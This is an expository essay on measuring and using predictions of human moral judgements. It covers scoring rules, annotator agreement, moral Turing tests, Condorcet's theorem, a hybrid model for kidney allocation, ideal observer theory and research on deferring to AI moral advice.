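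Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the largest gaps between the hybrid's predictions and the network's. Many arose when a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. The hybrid often predicted that people would spare the animal, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the person's extra value. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals regardless of the crossing signal. After four rounds of such changes, the hybrid matched the network's accuracy, and researchers could still inspect its weights.

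This method only works with a lot of data. On small samples the network predicted less accurately than the simple models, so treating its forecasts as the true pattern would have misled the researchers. They also checked three of their discoveries in new experiments. The model had needed a separate rule for criminals, and new participants did choose to save criminals over dogs 11 to 28 per cent less often than they chose to save other people over dogs.

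### Scoring a forecast of probabilities

Suppose again that 70 per cent of people answer "wrong". One predictor gives a probability of 1 that a person will answer "wrong", and another gives 0.7. If we count any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of "wrong", both are correct 70 per cent of the time, but only the second indicates that some people disagree.

A score based on squared error separates the two. Count the answer "wrong" as 1 and any other answer as 0, subtract the answer from the forecast, and square the result. The certain forecast has an error of 0 when the person answers "wrong" and 1 when they do not:

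0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

The forecast of 0.7 is never exactly right, but it is never far out either:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

For any forecast f in this example, the expected squared error is 0.21 + (f − 0.7)². It is lowest when the forecast equals the true share, 0.7, so exaggerating raises the error. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected error of 0.25. Even a perfect forecast has an expected error of 0.21 because people's answers vary.

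Another common measure, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual answer. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. In the same example, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.61 and a forecast of 0.99 scores 1.39. A forecast of complete certainty scores infinity if even one person disagrees.

Language models can do well on accuracy and badly on these measures. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the Claude 4.5 and GPT models agreed with people relatively often but had high cross-entropy, because they were overconfident where people were hesitant. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, agreed with people only 45 per cent of the time but was much closer to them in how often it was unsure.

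A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of people answer "wrong" in the cases where it forecasts 0.7. A successful predictor must also distinguish between cases. Suppose 90 per cent of people answer "wrong" in half the cases and 30 per cent do in the other half. A program that outputs 0.6 for every case is calibrated, because 60 per cent of all answers are "wrong", but its expected squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for a program that outputs the actual share for each case.

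A very simple forecast can also be hard to beat. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues asked each language model about each forum dilemma once for every human comment on it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. The average difference was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of models.

A program that predicted an even split for every dilemma would probably do about as well as the best single models. Russo and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from an even split to unanimity. If the dilemmas are also spread evenly within those levels, the program would be off by about 0.25 on average. On the most disputed dilemmas, where an even split would be nearly right, the GPT models were off by about 0.34. They often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

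### Easy, disputed and unfamiliar cases

Suppose a test has 90 cases on which everyone agrees and 10 disputed cases. A predictor that gets all the clear cases right and guesses on the disputed ones will have an average accuracy of 95 per cent. If people split 70 to 30 on each disputed case, the best possible accuracy is 97 per cent. Predicting the disputed cases as well as possible therefore raises the score by only two points over guessing.

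How many cases people dispute depends heavily on how researchers choose the cases. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three people judge 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher who sees a colleague and close friend bullying students must choose between reporting the friend and staying silent. Each pair of judges chose the same option in 65 to 68 per cent of the dilemmas.

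Two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0.32 when observed agreement is 0.66 and chance agreement is 0.5, which is the value Shafiei and colleagues report. It rose only to 0.36 after the judges had read what would happen under each option. But it was 0.92 when they had to say which option was better for a particular person in the story, so they understood the situations in much the same way but disagreed about what to do.

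If two people agree 66 per cent of the time, the reversed formula gives a maximum accuracy of about 78 per cent for predicting an unknown person's answer to these dilemmas. The true maximum is likely to be lower, because the formula gives too high a result when applied to average agreement, but three judges are too few for a precise estimate.

People agree much more on other test sets. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, the dataset whose builders had left out scenarios on which people disagreed. Two annotators gave the same verdict 88.1 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three annotators on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of the items.

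This does not mean that the models did as well as the annotators, because a majority is easier to match than one person. If every item had three valid answers, the average annotator must have matched the majority about 94 per cent of the time, although this slightly overstates the annotators' performance because each one's own vote counted towards the majority. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test the models against a fourth annotator.

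Researchers should report clear and disputed cases separately, because models can fail on either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models with people and, like Russo and colleagues, found the largest gaps where people disagreed most. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found the opposite in online advice about relationships, where commenters often tell people to leave partners who have abused or deceived them. The models were more cautious than the commenters, and the gap between them was 0.17 when at least half of the comments favoured leaving and 0.34 when at least 80 per cent did.

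Test cases should also be new to the predictor, which is hard to ensure when language models were trained on online forums. Russo and colleagues took 22,451 forum posts from the second half of 2024, had a language model rewrite them, and kept only the 7.2 per cent that the model no longer identified as coming from that forum.

Even unseen test cases can be easier to judge than real ones. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, found that the vast majority use ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A real patient's file might mention a broken promise once in thirty pages, and a predictor that weighs the promise correctly when it is highlighted may still miss it in the file.

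### Matching verdicts with different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked their annotators and the models to give reasons for their judgements. In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

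The same difference appeared across the other excuses. Annotators most often classified them as "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. When annotators named the moral principle at stake in an excuse, they chose promise-keeping most often, but the models rarely chose it.

The annotators also differed from one another in their reasons. For everyday wrongs, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number at least one selected. The average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators, 0.35 between an annotator and a model, and 0.69 among the three leading models. So models agreed with annotators almost as much as annotators agreed with each other, but the leading models agreed with each other much more. All five annotators came from a similar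 Central European background, and a more varied group might have agreed even less.

Russo and colleagues found that the reasons models gave for their verdicts on forum dilemmas were similarly narrow. The models' ten most frequently mentioned values made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's own top ten. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since dozens of people commented on each dilemma.

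If a predictor only has to match people's verdicts, it hasn't failed just because its reasons differ from theirs. But different reasons can be a sign that it will get new cases wrong. Suppose the driver had said that he didn't have to pay cash because he had borrowed the car. People who considered the theft irrelevant would presumably reject this excuse too, but a model that relied on the theft might accept it.

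Changing a case and comparing the model's verdicts is a better test of a predictor than reading its explanation. The experiment that changed one letter, so that "shaming" an elder became "shaving" him, was a test of this kind. An explanation can't settle whether the predictor has succeeded because, as Machidon and colleagues point out, the reasons in it may not be what produced the verdict.

### Moral Turing tests

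In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen and colleagues later adapted this into a moral Turing test, in which judges read answers to moral questions from people and machines and try to identify the source.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) carried out such a test in *A moral Turing test*. Qian works at Google DeepMind. They collected yes-or-no judgements with short justifications from 30 people and two OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family, using scenarios that included the trolley cases. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and recorded whether they agreed with it. These readers received a small bonus for each correct guess.

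Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants correctly distinguished people's answers from the older model's 64 per cent of the time, and from the newer model's 71 per cent of the time, so both models failed the test. These models are now several generations old, and current ones might be harder or easier to identify.

In scenarios like the footbridge, where the person deciding has to do the harm directly, participants agreed with the models' answers more often than with people's. On non-moral questions, they preferred people's answers. Overall, they were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not that was true. Garcia and colleagues also found that an answer's length, typing mistakes and use of "I" influenced whether participants thought a person or a machine had written it.

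A builder could therefore improve a program's chances in the test by adding typing mistakes, which would not improve its forecasts. Even a program that nobody could distinguish from a person might predict poorly. Suppose it answers each question by copying a randomly chosen person. Judges could only guess whether it was human, but in a case that splits people 70 to 30, its answer would match the next person's only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. Always giving the majority answer would match 70 per cent of the time, which is the best any single answer can do. A program that answered "70 per cent of people will call this wrong" would forecast the split perfectly but fail the test, because people do not usually answer moral questions with percentages.

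People's approval of an answer is also weak evidence of accurate prediction. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare ten pairs of passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The participants did not know at first that GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer was involved, about 80 per cent of them identified its passages more than half the time, according to the British Psychological Society's summary.

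University students had written the other passages, so GPT-4 did better than some undergraduates but not necessarily better than careful human writers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to GPT-4's writing style.

People can also approve of an answer they would not have given. Someone who thinks the bystander should pull the lever might give a high rating to a thoughtful argument against it, or even change their mind. To test whether a program can predict that person's judgement, researchers have to record the judgement before showing them the program's answer. An answer can be wrong even if people approve of it or can't tell that a machine wrote it.

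### A checklist for reading a reported score

- Population: check whose judgements the predictor is supposed to match, and what exact question those people answered.
- Baseline: compare the score with that of a simple rule, such as always giving the commonest answer or always forecasting an even split.
- Ceiling: look for repeated questions to the same person and for several people's answers to each case, since researchers cannot estimate the highest possible score without them.
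- Disputed cases: find the results for these separately from the results for clear cases, along with the number of each.
- Rewording: see whether the output stays the same when only the words change, and moves as people's answers do when a small edit changes the meaning.
- New cases: make sure the predictor did not learn from the test cases, as GenEth had from most of its test questions, and that some of them come from a different source than the training data.
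- Calibration: group the cases by forecast and check that about 70 per cent of people gave the verdict in question where the forecast was 0.7.

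## When a predicted verdict is a reason to act on it

Suppose a hospital learns from an accurate predictor that 80 per cent of the public would judge it wrong to give a kidney to a heavy drinker while a lighter drinker is waiting. The hospital still does not know whether this is wrong, and would not know even if the predictor were more accurate. To act on the prediction, it needs a reason to think these people are likely to be right, or a reason to follow their judgement even if they are not.

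Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer reasons of the second kind. The public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and people may stop supporting a hospital that ignores them. These reasons apply even if the public is mistaken about drinking, but paying for a hospital does not entitle a hostile majority to have Roma patients treated last.

### When agreement is evidence

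Condorcet, who showed that majority rankings can form a cycle, also proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and one judge's mistakes do not make another's more likely. For three judges, the probability that the majority is right is:

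p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each have a 0.6 probability of being right, independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right is 0.648. With 101 such judges, it is about 0.98. But if each judge's probability of being right is 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

The theorem assumes that judges make mistakes independently of one another, which is rarely true of moral judges. People often learn their moral views from the same families, schools and religions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 judges with a p of 0.6 were independent, a 60 to 40 split would multiply the odds in favour of the majority's answer by (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300. Few people would treat such a narrow majority as such strong evidence in a moral dispute.

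Showing that people do better than chance is also hard, because measuring p requires the correct answers, which the hospital lacks. Inconsistent answers can still put an upper limit on p. In the disease problem, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32 per cent when they were described as survivors. If one choice is correct, it is correct under both descriptions. Averaged over the two, the philosophers were right 55.5 per cent of the time if the gamble is correct and 44.5 per cent if the certain rescue is, so at best they did slightly better than chance.

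A bias that most people share does the most damage. If people have a 70 per cent chance of being right on four questions out of five, but a common prejudice lowers this to 30 per cent on the fifth, individuals are right 62 per cent of the time on average. The majority in a very large survey is right 80 per cent of the time, and surveying more people cannot improve on that. Answers split about 70 to 30 on both kinds of question, so the hospital can't tell from the result whether the prejudice affected it.

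Predicted agreement is therefore better evidence when it includes people with different upbringings and interests, who are less likely to share a bias, and when it holds after the question is reworded and people learn new information. Agreement that torturing a child for amusement is wrong meets these tests, unlike a modest majority on the footbridge case.

### The hybrid method step by step

One response to bias is to remove it before using the forecast. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon whose staff woke him at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Their method is meant to predict what such a surgeon would decide without these handicaps.

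They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming this, and conclude that researchers can estimate what people would believe under better conditions. Their method has six main steps:

1. Researchers ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
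2. They clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed. New participants then check the list.
3. They write cases in which the features conflict and ask who should get the kidney. People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each one counts.
4. A machine-learning program finds the model that best predicts each person's choices.
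5. The researchers correct the models for bias, ignorance and confusion.
6. A doctor who has to make a decision compares it with the corrected model's output.

In early surveys, the vast majority of participants wanted to exclude race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth. Almost all wanted to include urgency, waiting time and the chance of a successful transplant. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependents.

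The researchers correct for bias by leaving the excluded features out of the descriptions. This may not be enough, because a postcode can reveal a patient's likely race or wealth. They can also compare how often the model favours black and white patients who are alike in other respects, and adjust it if the rates differ. They can measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their answers change.

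Confusion is harder to identify. A participant might give dependents a lot of weight when each patient has nine listed features but not when each has three. She may have been overwhelmed, or she may think dependents matter more in combination with the other facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge this difficulty and say they have not tested all of these corrections.

If the corrected model's prediction matches the surgeon's judgement, they argue, he can be more confident than if it differs. A different prediction gives him a reason to think again and, if there is time, to consult an ethics committee. He still makes the decision. But a match with a model trained on his own past choices is not independent confirmation. It suggests that tiredness has not led him to make an unusual choice. If he has always undervalued older patients, the model's predictions will undervalue them too,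 unless the researchers recognised this as a bias and removed it.

### Ideal observers and the definition of bias

The method draws on the ideal observer theory that the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in the early 1950s. Firth proposed that calling an act wrong roughly means that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. The table compares his observer with a corrected predictor.

| | Firth's ideal observer | Corrected predictor |
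|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows every non-moral fact | Uses the facts that researchers supply |
| Imagination | Vividly imagines everyone's experience | Works from recorded choices |
| Impartiality | Has no special interest in any person or group | Leaves out features that somebody has listed as biases |
| Disapproval | Defines what is wrong | Is evidence of what is wrong |

The last row matters most. Some ideal observer theorists hold that the observers' disapproval makes an act wrong, while others treat it only as evidence that the act is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note this distinction and rely on the weaker claim, that disapproval is evidence, so they can accept that even an ideal observer might be mistaken.

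They also say that their approach avoids the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists, because it does not specify whether ideal observers judge by consequences or by rules. But the dispute can return when somebody decides what counts as a distortion. Many people feel revulsion at the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge. Some consequentialists think this revulsion is a reaction to physical contact that clouds judgement, while a deontologist may think it is how a decent person recognises that the push violates the man's rights. A builder who corrects for "excessive emotion" in this case has to side with one of them.

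Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that they apply people's own standards. Most people admit that ignorance, confusion and bias should not determine moral judgements, even if they don't notice these influences in themselves. This works well for race, which nearly everyone in their surveys rejected as a reason, but it does not settle whether a criminal record should count. If the majority decides what counts as a bias, a prejudice that most people openly defend will never count as one. If each person decides, Nadia and Victor can have models with different corrections, but a hospital with a single policy must choose between them. The builders could instead run the model under several definitions of bias and report whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, they do not have to choose a definition.

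Removing the agreed distortions might not lead people to the same verdict. Richard Brandt objected to Firth in 1955 that two observers with all the ideal qualities could react differently to the same act. A 1979 experiment also counts against assuming that informed people will converge. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it does not. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and both reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards. This evidence is limited, because self-reported change is a weak measure and two short summaries fall far short of ideal information.

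Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not need idealised judgements to converge if their model only helps one surgeon apply his own values. But if the model is to guide a whole hospital and idealised judgements differ, someone still has to choose between them, just as with actual judgements.

### Checking an answer that nobody has given

Maria, who wanted Ann to have the last ventilator, has never judged the case while fully informed, well rested and free of bias, so nobody can compare the model's output with the judgement she would make under those conditions.

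Researchers can test each correction separately, for example by checking whether the model predicts how people's answers change after they learn about Ben's allergy, or after they sleep. To predict what Maria would say if she were both informed and rested, researchers have to assume something about how the two effects combine. She might reconsider her view of Ben only if she learns about the allergy when she is rested. In that case, adding the two separate effects would give the wrong answer.

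The order of the corrections could also matter. Maria might end up favouring a lottery if she hears the arguments about fairness first, but favouring Ben if she hears the medical facts first. She would then have no single idealised judgement to predict until somebody specified an order.

A simpler test would be to show Maria the model's output and ask whether she accepts it as her considered view. But she might accept it only because a computer attributed it to her.

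### How a forecast can change the judgement

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Doyle and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer, tested whether this happens. They told participants that an AI had assessed their moral values, but there was no AI, and the researchers assigned the assessments at random. Participants then chose between two kidney patients, one who would live longer and one who had more dependents.

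In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, received the assessment and judged the same ten pairs again. The assessment made no detectable difference to their answers. Chan and colleagues suspected that people had already settled on a rule, so in two further experiments, with 322 and 369 people, they gave the assessment before any choices. Participants first rated 14 statements about which features matter, and this made the assessment believable. The table shows how often participants then chose the patient who would live longer.

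| Assessment | Second experiment (per cent) | Third experiment (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 |
| "AI": you care more about life expectancy | 56 | 45 |
| "AI": you care more about dependents | 40 | 42 |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about life expectancy | | 60 |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about dependents | | 42 |

In a poster on the study, Chan and colleagues reported as their main finding that AI feedback, even if fake, can influence moral judgements. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The 11-point difference in the second experiment just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), even though they tested for a change in only one direction. The 5-point difference in the third was further from it (p = 0.15). Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect in either experiment. Only the psychologists'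 supposed assessment of life expectancy clearly changed people's choices (p < 0.001). A label that people trust more may have a larger effect, and people may now trust AI more than they did in 2020.

Even a moderate effect would complicate the scoring of a predictor. Let b be the share of people who would choose patient A if they saw no forecast, f the forecast they see, and k how strongly they move towards it:

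share who choose A = b + k(f − b)

If b is 0.45 and f is 0.60, the forecast is 15 points too high. If people move halfway towards it (k = 0.5), the share becomes 0.525, and the forecast looks only 7.5 points too high because it has changed people's answers. If people react against it to the same degree (k = −0.5), the share falls to 0.375 and the error grows to 22.5 points. If builders retrain the program on these answers, the new training data will include the effects of its own earlier forecasts.

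The surgeon can reduce the problem by writing down his choice before he looks at the model's output. Asking the model for reasons may not protect users. *Justification optional* describes an experiment with 1,269 people. They accepted a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma no more readily with an argument than without one.

### Google Morals and the case for deferring

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare their proposal to GPS, which drivers often rightly trust over their own sense of direction. The philosopher Robert Howell began with a similar comparison in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012). He sees nothing wrong with depending on Google Maps to find a restaurant. But he then imagines an app called Google Morals that gives correct answers to moral questions. A user who wonders whether to push the man off the footbridge types in the question and believes the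 answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with this, even if the app is reliable and the user knows it.

Howell defines deference as holding a belief because someone else holds it. A person who asks for advice and comes to see the reasons for it is no longer deferring. Relying on an expert for facts, such as whether fish feel pain, seems harmless to him. He finds it somewhat troubling to ask a priest to work out what your own values imply, and more so if you don't know which values the priest is using. He finds it most troubling to take the values themselves from someone else.

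One explanation is that the user of Google Morals knows that an act is wrong without understanding why. Howell thinks this is only part of the answer. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it, but cannot explain her reasons. We admire her even though she lacks understanding. He argues that the app's user lacks a connection between the belief and her character. Being told that suffering is bad does not make her care about it, motivate her to prevent it or help her judge the next case.

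Howell criticises the state of the person who defers, but he accepts that deferring is often the right thing to do, both for young children and for adults who would otherwise be likely to act wrongly.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that, other things being equal, we are morally required to minimise the risk of doing wrong. So if an adviser is more likely to be right than we are, deferring can be admirable and even obligatory. A surgeon who trusted his own worse judgement in order to exercise his virtues would make a patient bear the risk. Sliwa, in *In defense of moral testimony*, goes further and argues that relying on others is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is justified, but that explanations of it based on virtue, understanding,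 emotion and autonomy all fail.

 

Google Morals is assumed to be reliable about right and wrong, whereas a predictor is at best reliable about what people judge. Enoch's argument therefore supports following a predicted majority only to the extent that the majority is likely to be right. The surgeon at 3 a.m. has a stronger reason to follow the prediction, because the model estimates what he would decide when rested and informed, and he has good reason to trust that judgement over the one he makes half asleep. If the model also lists the features behind its output, he may notice that he overlooked a patient's eight years on the waiting list. He can then change his mind for that reason, which is not deference on Howell's definition.

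### Whether people want ethical advice from AI

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) studied how willing people are to take ethical advice from AI. They used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4 one example of Appiah's writing, had it answer the same dilemmas, and divided 642 online participants into three groups.

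The first group read only the dilemmas and preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6 per cent of cases. The second group read both answers, labelled by source, and chose Appiah's answer 53.2 per cent of the time. The third group read the answers without labels and chose his 46.3 per cent of the time.

The fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would like advice from, while the second said which answer was more useful. The second and third groups are easier to compare, and the difference between them suggests that knowing the source lowered the AI's figure by about 7 percentage points.

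None of these figures measures whether the advice was right. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, Appiah attributed the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If he is right, readers liked the answers partly because they were close to what people already think. An algorithm that predicts majority opinion well would appeal to readers for the same reason, even when the majority is wrong.

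People can also follow advice from a source they trust less than others. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Different standards for people and machines

A predictor trained on judgements of surgeons forecasts how people will judge surgeons. But a hospital that lets a program allocate kidneys needs to know what people think the program and its designers may each do. Chen and Xie treat the standards for a person, a program and its designers as separate. In their mine train experiment, approval of the robot's act fell when the description mentioned the engineers who had programmed it.

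Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. The first is that a repairman who diverts the train makes one terrible choice in an emergency, whereas engineers who program a robot to do it turn that choice into a rule for every future case. The second is that people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. Participants' written comments give the second explanation some support. Among those who judged the programmed robot, about 12 per cent gave as their main objection that robots are not moral agents, compared with 8 per cent when the description left out the engineers. A language model classified the comments, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory.

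The difference may be larger for decisions about kidneys than for decisions about trains. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff, who found that when resources are scarce, people are more likely to want fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit if an AI is deciding than if a human is. People who accept a surgeon choosing the patient who will live longer might therefore want a program to draw lots. To find out, researchers would have to ask them directly whether a hospital may install a program that always chooses the patient who will live longer.
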